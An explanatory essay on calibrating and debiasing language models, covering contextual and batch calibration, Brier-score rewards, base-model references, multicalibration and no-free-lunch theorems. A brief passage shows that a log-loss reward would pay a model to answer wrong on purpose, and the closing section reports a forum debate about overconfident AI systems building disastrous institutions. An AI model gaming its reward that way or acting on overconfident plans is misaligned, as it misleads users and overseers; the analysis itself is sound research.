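To estimate this preference, Zhao and colleagues replaced the new input with an empty one, such as "N/A". After one negative and one positive review, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. They then divided the model's probability for each label by its probability for the empty input. If $p_i$ is the probability of label $i$ for the real input and $c_i$ is its probability for the empty one, the corrected value is

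$$\frac{p_i / c_i}{\sum_j p_j / c_j}.$$

Suppose the empty input gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a real input gives 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing the real input's probabilities by the empty input's gives 1.14 and 0.67, which rescale to 0.63 and 0.37. If the empty input gives 0.5 and 0.5, the correction changes nothing.

The largest gains came where the uncorrected model did badly. With four examples, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news by topic rose from 61.0% to 85.9%. Where accuracy was already high, the correction could add little and sometimes lowered it slightly. On movie reviews with eight examples, the same model went from 95.6% to 95.3%. These figures measure accuracy. Zhao and colleagues point out that their "calibration" differs from the statistical kind, which compares confidence with accuracy.

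The method assumes that an unbiased model would give every label the same probability for an empty input. But suppose 70% of the reviews on a site really are positive, and the model has learned this. Its 0.7 probability of "positive" for an empty review then reflects the base rate rather than a bias, and dividing by it discards useful information. If the model gives an actual review a 0.8 probability of being positive, that could be exactly right, and the corrected 0.63 would be too low. Multiplying by the true base rate after the division would fix this, but it requires knowing that rate.

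The estimate can also be wrong because an input meant to be empty can itself favor one answer. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 models on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" as both question and sentence, the model favored "yes", possibly because the two texts matched. Suppose a model has no preference on real inputs but gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on this one. If the correct answer to a real input is "yes" and the model gives it 0.6, the correction would lower that to 0.39 and make the model's answer wrong.

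The table shows accuracy for a smaller and a larger PaLM 2 model with three ways of estimating the bias. The second uses random words from the task, and the third uses the model's average output over a batch of real, unlabeled inputs.

| Test and model | No correction | "N/A" | Random words | Batch average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, smaller | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| QNLI, larger | 64.7% | 69.7% | 69.0% | 87.9% |
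| Average of 13 tasks, smaller | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |
| Average of 13 tasks, larger | 75.2% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 81.1% |

On QNLI, the "N/A" correction lowered the smaller model's score by 24 points but helped the larger model, which had more bias to correct. The batch average did best in all four rows and needed only about ten inputs to work well. Compared with no correction, it lowered the larger model's accuracy by 1.6 to 3.0 points on three of the 13 tasks, although Zhou and colleagues describe its advantage as consistent.

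Using the batch average to measure bias also requires an assumption about base rates. If 80% of the inputs in a batch really have the same label, a perfect model's average output will be 80% for that label, and the method will correct this as if it were bias. Labeled examples can reduce the problem. Zhou and colleagues used some to choose how much of the average to subtract, including none if no correction was needed. This raised the smaller model's average accuracy by about one point, though accuracy fell on five tasks.

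### Training on outcomes

If someone can check the answers, a developer can reward a model directly for accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

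$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For a given answer, the reward is highest when $q = p$. It then equals $p^2$, so the model should also give the answer that is most likely to be right.

Log loss can't simply replace the Brier score here. With log loss, a model that correctly states its probability $p$ of being right would earn an average reward of $p$ minus the entropy of $p$, which is −0.19 at $p = 0.5$. A certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn zero. A model would therefore earn more by deliberately answering wrong whenever its best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty is never larger than 1.

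None of this requires the model to start with a bias. If a model's stated confidence already equals its chance of being right, the penalty $(q-p)^2$ is zero and doesn't push the confidence up or down. Training can still make the model better informed. For example, Forecaster A, whose forecasts were calibrated but uninformative, could learn from outcomes to tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information needed to answer. They also tested it on six other question sets it hadn't trained on. All confidence values in the table are stated confidence.

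| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward, accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 1 on both tests, as they would if the model always claimed to be certain. Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but ECE fell on HotpotQA, because accuracy rose, and increased only on the other questions.

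RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, but its Brier score there was 0.21, not far below the 0.235 that a model with the same accuracy would get by assigning 62% confidence to every answer. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering overall confidence, and less from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar questions, about half of the base model's calibration error remained after RLCR.

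Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, varied the weight of the Brier term in this kind of reward and found that settings that improved calibration tended to lower accuracy. This is consistent with the formula, which describes the best possible model rather than how training reaches it.

One proposed method rewards the gap in confidence between more and less promising stages of the model's reasoning. By itself, this reward would push a calibrated model toward overconfidence. If the more promising stages lead to a right answer 70% of the time and the others 30% of the time, the true gap is 40 points, but claiming 100% and 0% gives a gap of 100 points. The method gets its confidence estimates from a small separate network trained with log loss, which works against such exaggeration.

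*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a research post from an Anthropic fellowship program, describes using the Brier score as a reward for forecasting events. Training with this reward improved both calibration and resolution, the ability to separate likely from unlikely events. Supervised fine-tuning improved resolution less and made calibration worse. Using the Brier score requires waiting for the events or already knowing how they turned out.

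### Borrowing the base model's confidence

When correct answers aren't available, a base model can serve as a reference. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose the temperature that brings a post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to a base model's. Their method, DACA (disagreement-aware confidence alignment), uses only questions on which both models prefer the same answer.

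The other questions would distort the fit. Suppose there are two answers, the post-trained model prefers A, and the base model gives A only 30%. Temperature scaling can't change which answer ranks first, so the post-trained model's probability for A can't go below 50%. The closest match is 50%, which requires an infinite temperature. Enough questions like this would make the post-trained model underconfident everywhere. With three or more options, a finite temperature can fit better when the base model favors the post-trained model's close second choice. This is an exception to Luo and colleagues' claim that, with any number of options, the temperature becomes infinite if the base model gives A less than an equal share.

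On MMLU, DACA reduced the average ECE of the post-trained Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Temperature scaling with a small set of known answers reached 0.097. The reference model can come from a different family. On medical exam questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma's base model as the reference, and to about 0.08 with two other base models whose own calibration was worse.

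DACA needs a reference model that is better calibrated than the post-trained model, and it has no way to detect when this condition fails. On questions where the base and post-trained models choose the same answer, they are right equally often. If the post-trained model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time on these questions, but the base model is only 75% confident, the base model is underconfident. DACA would still lower the post-trained model's confidence to about 75%. This could happen even if the base model is calibrated over all questions. When two models agree, their answer is more likely to be right than usual, so the base model may be underconfident on the questions DACA selects.

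BaseCal, the method from Tan and colleagues, replaces the post-trained model's confidence. In the version used for their TriviaQA results, the base model scores every answer, which requires running a second model. Another version takes less compute. It trains a linear map from the post-trained model's last internal state to the base model's, then applies the base model's output layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two versions give similar results. Both come close to temperature scaling fitted to known answers on TriviaQA, but are far worse than it on Natural Questions and SQuAD.

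| ECE for Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model, uncorrected | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.526 |
| BaseCal, base model scores answers | 0.031 | 0.246 | 0.296 |
| BaseCal, linear map | 0.039 | 0.249 | 0.313 |
| Temperature scaling with known answers | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.091 |

Without known answers, the corrected confidence can only be as good as the reference. A post-trained model that was already calibrated on Natural Questions would take on the base model's calibration errors.

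### Training against a biased model

Some methods require a bias, and their users build a biased model on purpose. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a model that relies only on a known shortcut. For example, it might use only the presence of the word "not" to predict whether two sentences contradict each other. They then train the main model in combination with the biased one, and afterwards use the main model alone.

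In one version of the method, the combined odds are the product of the two models' odds. Suppose 80% of the training sentences with "not" are contradictions, which is odds of 4. The biased model supplies those odds, so the main model learns odds of 1 for the word and has to rely on the rest of the sentence. If the biased model has learned nothing, it always gives odds of 1, and the main model has to learn the odds of 4 itself. The method then has no effect, because this is the same as ordinary training.

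Debiasing with a biased model can do harm if the shortcut is valid. If sentences with "not" are also contradictions 80% of the time in practice, the main model has lost a real base rate, just as contextual calibration discards one when it divides by an accurate prior. Whoever designs the biased model has to decide which patterns count as bias.

*Learning from Failure* (Nam and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut. The method trains two networks together, pushing the first toward whatever patterns are easiest to learn and training the second more heavily on examples the first gets wrong. This works if the easy patterns are misleading. If the data has no misleading shortcut, those examples may just be difficult or mislabeled, and emphasizing them could make the second network worse.

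### Relying on agreement among answers

Consistency methods rely on the idea that true beliefs fit together, so a more consistent set of answers is more likely to be correct. They use neither known answers nor a second model's confidence. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a measure from Wen and colleagues (2025) that scores a set of answers by how well a judge model can predict each one from the others. In a related procedure, a model answers many questions separately, then repeatedly answers each one again with all the other questions and answers in the prompt.

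But false beliefs can also be consistent with each other. A model trained on medieval astronomy could generate the claims that the Earth stands still, the Sun circles it and the stars turn around it once a day. Each claim supports the others, and making the set more consistent would only remove any correct answer that didn't fit. Tan and colleagues warn that agreement between samples doesn't reliably indicate accuracy when a model repeats the same error.

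Making a model's answers consistent can leave its confidence far too high, even if its original probabilities were calibrated. Suppose three claims are either all true or all false, and a model judges each one independently with a 60% chance of being right. If it then changes any odd one out to match the other two, its accuracy rises to 64.8%. If the model had been right only 40% of the time, its accuracy would fall to 35.2%. In both cases, the three answers now agree, so anyone who treats agreement as confidence would put it at 100%.

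The post's main evidence for the measure is that models with more predictable answers also rank higher on LMArena, a website where people vote for the response they prefer. According to the post, the link didn't depend on response length or style. But votes measure preference rather than truth, so a popular misconception could improve both scores. Base models were the best judges, and larger base models did better, while larger chat models did worse. This indirectly supports using base models as a reference, with the same limitation.

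### Penalizing predictable changes in belief

Another approach that doesn't need known answers is to train a model until its Martingale Score, the slope that relates changes in belief to initial beliefs, is close to zero. But a model can score zero by never changing its beliefs, however wrong they are, because the slope is zero when every change is zero.

There is a deeper problem, because the penalty can also punish a model for correcting its own overconfidence. Let $m$ be the base rate and $e$ the probability that the evidence justifies. Suppose the model's first belief is too far from the base rate by a factor of $k$:

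$$b_{\text{prior}} = m + k(e - m).$$

If the model reasons well and ends at $e$, its belief changes by

$$\Delta b = e - b_{\text{prior}} = \left(\frac{1}{k} - 1\right)(b_{\text{prior}} - m).$$

The slope is therefore $1/k - 1$, which is minus one third for forecaster B, where $k = 1.5$. High beliefs predictably fall and low ones rise, which violates the martingale property even though every change is an improvement. New evidence doesn't alter this result as long as the changes it causes are unrelated to the first belief.

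More generally, if the final beliefs are too far from the base rate by a factor of $k'$, the slope is $k'/k - 1$. This is zero only if $k' = k$, so a model passes the test only if it stays exactly as overconfident as it was. A model that removed half of the excess, going from 1.5 to 1.25, would have a slope of about −0.17, and a penalty would push it back toward its original error.

The formula also gives a positive slope when a model corrects initial beliefs that were too close to the base rate. Some of the entrenchment He and colleagues reported could therefore be improvement.

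The martingale penalty therefore works properly only if the model's first beliefs are already calibrated, which is the opposite of needing a bias to start from. A developer who knew the outcomes could check this first, or could instead reward the final belief with the Brier score. The slope would then be useful for diagnosis, because if the final beliefs are calibrated, a slope of −1/3 means that the first ones were too extreme by a factor of 1.5.

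### Corrections that don't carry over

A method that works on one error may fail on another. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested a remedy based on the finding that people can sometimes improve their judgments by averaging several of their own guesses. The model is prompted to give five estimates with weights, and a program averages them. The main study covered six model configurations and five kinds of bias, including anchoring on an irrelevant number, hindsight bias and neglect of base rates.

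Jhang fixed 45 tests in advance, and 11 confirmed an effect in a particular direction. Only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. After reading that an event had happened, gpt-oss-120b was supposed to give it a probability of 100%, but its error was larger when it gave five estimates. This may be because no estimate can exceed 100%, so any variation among the five brings their average below the right answer. Requiring a model to consider alternatives can therefore worsen an answer that would have been correct.

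In a later experiment, Jhang compared prompts that asked for several estimates with prompts that also asked for weights. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points. But for the same set of estimates, a weighted average differed from a plain one by less than 0.1 points. The extra error therefore came from what the prompt asked the model to write, not from how the program combined the numbers.

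The truth-seeking experiments showed a similar lack of transfer between training methods. They covered seven faults, including confirmation bias, inconsistent beliefs and telling people what they find acceptable. When the researchers trained a model against one fault and tested it on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. None of the training improved accuracy on forecasting questions, and prompts that did better at forecasting were no better at judging academic papers.

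One exception was rewarding a model for mentioning more of the considerations that people had raised, which led to large improvements on other faults and other subjects. Training on the Brier score afterward worked poorly, even though the two methods seem complementary, since the first broadens the model's reasoning and the second improves its final judgment. These results are preliminary, according to the post.

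Two faults in the same model can also need opposite corrections. Gemma 3 12B kept its first answer too often when that answer was visible, but overreacted to opposing advice when the answer was hidden. A prompt to take objections more seriously might help in the first case but would probably make the second worse.

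## Whether an unbiased model can exist

Several debiasing methods need to start from a well-calibrated model, but whether any model starts out unbiased depends on what "unbiased" means. A model can easily be right on average, and with labeled data it can be calibrated for a particular population of questions. But no model can be calibrated on every possible group of cases unless it knows every answer, and none can generalize without an inductive bias.

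### Right on average

The weakest requirement is that the average forecast equals the base rate. Forecaster A meets this requirement by forecasting the base rate every time. The requirement doesn't rule out overconfidence, because forecaster B is overconfident and also meets it.

### Calibrated on a stated population

With enough labeled cases, we can calibrate a forecaster by replacing each forecast with how often the event followed it. If 100 cases share a forecast, the standard error of that frequency is at most 5 percentage points, so about 1,000 cases are enough to roughly correct ten forecast values.

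Simpler corrections sometimes fail even with labels. Tan and colleagues report that temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU from 0.107 to 0.031. For Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced the ECE only from 0.257 to 0.226.

A model can also lose its calibration when the mix of questions changes. The earlier model, which gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right and always states 70% confidence, is calibrated only if half the questions are easy. If 80% are easy, it is right 82% of the time and therefore underconfident. If only 20% are easy, it is right 58% of the time and therefore overconfident. To be calibrated on every mix, the model has to be calibrated on easy and hard questions separately, which requires telling them apart.

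### Calibrated on every group

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) studies how to calibrate forecasts for many overlapping groups at once. In one example, a bank estimates how likely each applicant is to repay a loan. If the bank gives every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average probability, its forecasts are calibrated for the community as a whole but too low for the members who are likely to repay.

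The stronger standard they propose is *multicalibration*. Let $x_i$ be the forecast for case $i$, and let $p_i^*$ be its true probability in light of all the information the forecaster has. The forecasts are multicalibrated for a family of groups, within a tolerance $\alpha$, if every group $S$ in the family and every forecast value $v$ satisfy

$$\bigl|\,v - \mathbb{E}[\,p_i^* \mid i \in S,\; x_i = v\,]\,\bigr| \leq \alpha.$$

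The formal definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group. For a language model, the groups could be subjects, languages or combinations such as medical questions in Polish.

We can build such a forecaster by repeated correction. We look for a group and a forecast value where the forecasts are off by more than $\alpha$ on average, shift those forecasts by the average error, and look again. If the shifted cases make up a share $w$ of the population and were off by $d$ on average, the mean squared distance from the true probabilities falls by $wd^2$. For example, correcting a tenth of the population by 10 percentage points lowers it by 0.001. This squared distance starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so we can make at most 1,000 such corrections.

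Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that any forecaster can become multicalibrated without increasing its squared distance from the true probabilities, so multicalibration doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Their simplest bound on the number of labeled cases needed only doubles when the number of groups grows from 1,000 to a million, but halving either the tolerance or the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 64. They also give a method that needs fewer cases.

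Calibration on *every* group would require knowing every answer. Suppose a model forecasts 70% for a set of cases. The cases in which the event happened form one group, where the forecast should have been 100%, and the rest form another, where it should have been 0%. The same argument applies to any forecast between 0% and 100%, so every forecast would have to be either 0% or 100%, and correct.

Failing this test isn't a fault, because nobody could have identified those groups in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both cities. The mayor of A could still complain that the forecaster gave her sunny days a higher chance of rain than B's, but nothing distinguished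 A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance.

The mayor wants the average forecast on sunny days to be the same in both cities. This is another common meaning of "unbiased", and it conflicts with calibration except in special cases, such as when the forecasts are perfect.

### Free of inductive bias

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the data equally well. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner without any such preference can't go beyond the cases it has already seen.

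*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal as an example. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules.

Suppose a learner has tried seven of the eight kinds, all but the hot, bright and reeking one, and found the hot ones tasty and the cold ones not. Only two of the 256 rules still fit. One is that hot bowls are tasty, and the other is that hot bowls are tasty unless they are both bright and reeking. A learner that considers these rules equally likely has to give the untried kind a 50% chance of being tasty. More generally, after a learner has tried $k$ kinds, $2^{8-k}$ rules still fit, and half of them make any given untried kind tasty.

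Most people would choose the simpler rule, and that preference is an inductive bias. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) say that without bias, predictions about unobserved cases are no better than random guesses. One source of bias is the language in which a program describes its rules. A program that can only describe rules about one feature will predict that the eighth bowl is tasty. If that bowl is really an exception, the program can't learn this even after the bowl is tasted, because it can't express a rule that accounts for the exception. Utgoff and Mitchell propose a framework that lets a program extend its own language when necessary.

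The no-free-lunch theorem extends the argument from single cases to averages over all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it with someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the previous days' breakfasts. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and bad breakfasts. Any prediction method makes no errors on one sequence, one error on three, two errors on another three, and three errors on the last. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average.

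*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) applies this reasoning to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing the learning method that makes the fewest errors on held-out data. Averaged over all possible problems, cross-validation does no better on unseen cases than choosing the method that makes the most errors on held-out data.

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to the share of wrong answers, but not to every way of scoring probabilities. If all rules are equally likely, each unseen case has a 50% chance of going either way. A forecast of 50% then has the best expected Brier score, and any other forecast about an unseen case is overconfident. A learner without inductive bias would then be perfectly calibrated but would never learn anything about new cases.

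The usual reply is that real problems aren't drawn uniformly from all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the uniform assumption is unjustified and amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert's later article, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), examines what we can establish about an algorithm without assuming anything about the problems it will face. It also discusses "free lunch" theorems, in which some algorithms do have an advantage.

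Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) support this reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. At most one in 512 bit strings of a given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself, so uniformly random data can almost never be compressed much. But the real datasets they tested were highly compressible. They also turned tables of airline delay and click data into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. These networks generalized well, which suggests that a preference for simple patterns is useful in very different fields.

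A model can therefore have a strong inductive bias without making systematic errors, as long as the bias suits the problems the model faces. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take a set of candidate rules as an input along with the data. This makes the inductive bias explicit and lets us prove how well the method does relative to the rules we chose.

### Neutral in opinion

People also call a model unbiased if it doesn't favor one side of a political or moral dispute. Whether a model meets this standard is a question about values, because no later outcome can show which side was right. A model might give both sides equal space, match public opinion or decline to answer, and these policies can conflict.

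Even measuring a model's opinions is difficult. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three post-trained models on multiple-choice opinion questions. The models chose the first option about 78% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. If a survey didn't vary the order of the options, researchers could easily mistake this preference for an opinion.

### Candidate starting points

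A language model has inductive biases even before training, when its parameters are random. Goldblum and colleagues found that randomly initialized GPT models already assign higher probability to continuations that keep a sequence of numbers simple. An untrained model would still be calibrated on a balanced test if it gave each of four answer letters a probability of 25%, but those probabilities would reflect no knowledge of the questions.

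A base model contains much more knowledge and is well calibrated on some kinds of questions. But it has learned how often people write about things, which can differ from how often those things happen.

A developer could try to correct this bias by filtering the training text. In the earlier example, accidents happen on one trip in 1,000 but account for about 9% of the trips mentioned. Removing 90% of the accident stories would reduce their share to about 1%, which is still ten times too high. Removing 99% would bring it close to the true rate, and removing all of them would leave a model that never predicts an accident. To choose the right amount, the developer would need to know the true accident rate first, and the right amount would differ for every other subject.

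Kalai and colleagues use the example of birthdays to argue that a calibrated base model would still make errors about facts it has rarely seen, even if every false statement were filtered out of its training text.

### Swapping the training after pretraining

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether language models get cognitive biases, the kind of systematic errors of judgment that psychologists study in people, from pretraining or from later training. They used two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and the collections of instructions and example responses that developers had used to fine-tune them, Tulu 2 for OLMo and Flan for T5. They fine-tuned each base model on both collections, with three random seeds each time, which produced 12 models. Similar biases among models with the same base would point to pretraining as the source,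 while similar biases among models with the same instructions would point to fine-tuning.

They measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to questions with and without a trigger. To test anchoring, for example, they asked what percentage of some resource to use for a purpose. In the version with the trigger, they first asked whether the percentage should be above 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the trigger moved the model's answers in the direction expected from people.

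The table shows three of the biases, with the fine-tuned models' scores averaged over the three seeds. The certainty effect is a preference for sure outcomes over uncertain ones of higher value. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The belief bias scores here are for logically valid arguments.

| Base model | Instructions | Certainty effect | Belief bias | Confirmation bias |
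|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | none | 0.00 | 0.04 | not reported |
| OLMo 7B | Tulu 2 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| OLMo 7B | Flan | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| T5 11B | none | 0.09 | −0.03 | not reported |
| T5 11B | Flan | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| T5 11B | Tulu 2 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The direction of the certainty effect and belief bias depended on the base model, whichever instructions the researchers used. They had chosen these two biases because earlier fine-tuned versions of OLMo and T5 showed them in opposite directions, so the pattern may be unusually clear for these two.

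The pattern was much weaker over all 32 biases. The researchers used a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models are closer to their own group than to the other one. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base, 0.028 by instructions and 0.014 at random. Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base. For models with the same instructions, the difference was about 4%. The base also mattered more in six fully fine-tuned models that other developers built from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B.

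Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The base models barely showed the biases before fine-tuning. Of the six scores in the study, only T5's 0.09 for the certainty effect differed significantly from zero. Pretraining may have planted biases that fine-tuning reveals, or it may only have affected how each model responds to fine-tuning. The base models may also have been too weak to answer such questions consistently, since they scored 28.6% and 23.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.
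- OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the experiment can't attribute the biases to the pretraining text.
- Random seeds made a large difference for some biases. With the same base and instructions, T5's score for favoring its own group was −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67.
- To save computing power, the researchers trained a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

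The scores for confirmation bias are all close to zero, so this test provides no evidence that either base model passed on a tendency towards it. However, the test covers only one format and two fairly weak base models.

### A sound reference or a biased one

Tan and colleagues view base models more favorably and use them as a reference for correcting post-trained ones. They found that every kind of post-training they tested in Olmo 2 worsened calibration on TriviaQA. But their results also show that a base model can be a good reference for one set of questions and a poor one for another.

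This view conflicts less than it seems to with the claim that cognitive biases come from pretraining, because calibration tests and bias tests measure different errors. Prompts that contain an irrelevant high number are a group in the sense of multicalibration, and a model can be badly calibrated on that group but well calibrated overall. Suppose one prompt in 100 contains such a number, and the number raises an otherwise calibrated model's forecast by 10 percentage points. The model's overall expected calibration error (ECE) would rise by only about 0.001, which an ordinary calibration test wouldn't detect.

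Itzhak and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but they suggest that others could study it with the same design. If ECE depended mainly on the base model, regardless of which instructions researchers used, overconfidence would also originate in pretraining. Comparisons between base and post-trained models suggest that post-training has a large effect too, but they don't separate the two influences as this design does.

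### Whether a capable system would correct itself

An unbiased starting point would matter less if a capable system could find and correct its own overconfidence. Posters on an online AI forum argued about this in 2026. One worried that the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society might be too confident in their own plans and, even without bad intentions, build technologies or institutions that seem safe but turn out to be disastrous.

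Another poster replied that any system capable enough to be dangerous would notice its overconfidence after a few mistakes and learn to correct it. The main counterargument was that noticing an error is easier than fixing it. The most successful people aren't usually the best calibrated, perhaps because working on calibration takes effort away from other skills. A system that corrected its confidence might likewise get worse at other things. A third argument was that overconfident systems would often fail at their plans, giving people some warning before a disaster.

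A system could detect its own overconfidence sooner when the error is larger and when it gets feedback more often. If it is 90% confident but right only 80% of the time, it needs about 36 checked cases before the gap is twice the standard error. If it is 99.9% confident but right 99.7% of the time, it needs about 1,000. It would get that many quickly on routine programming tasks, but not on decisions about new institutions, which are rare and may take years to judge.

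For rare decisions, a system would have to rely on calibration learned from other tasks. The poster who raised the problem doubted that good calibration on forecasting questions would carry over to a system's judgments about its own work. Damani and colleagues' results give this doubt some support, because rewarding accurate confidence helped much less on unfamiliar questions than on the kind they used in training.
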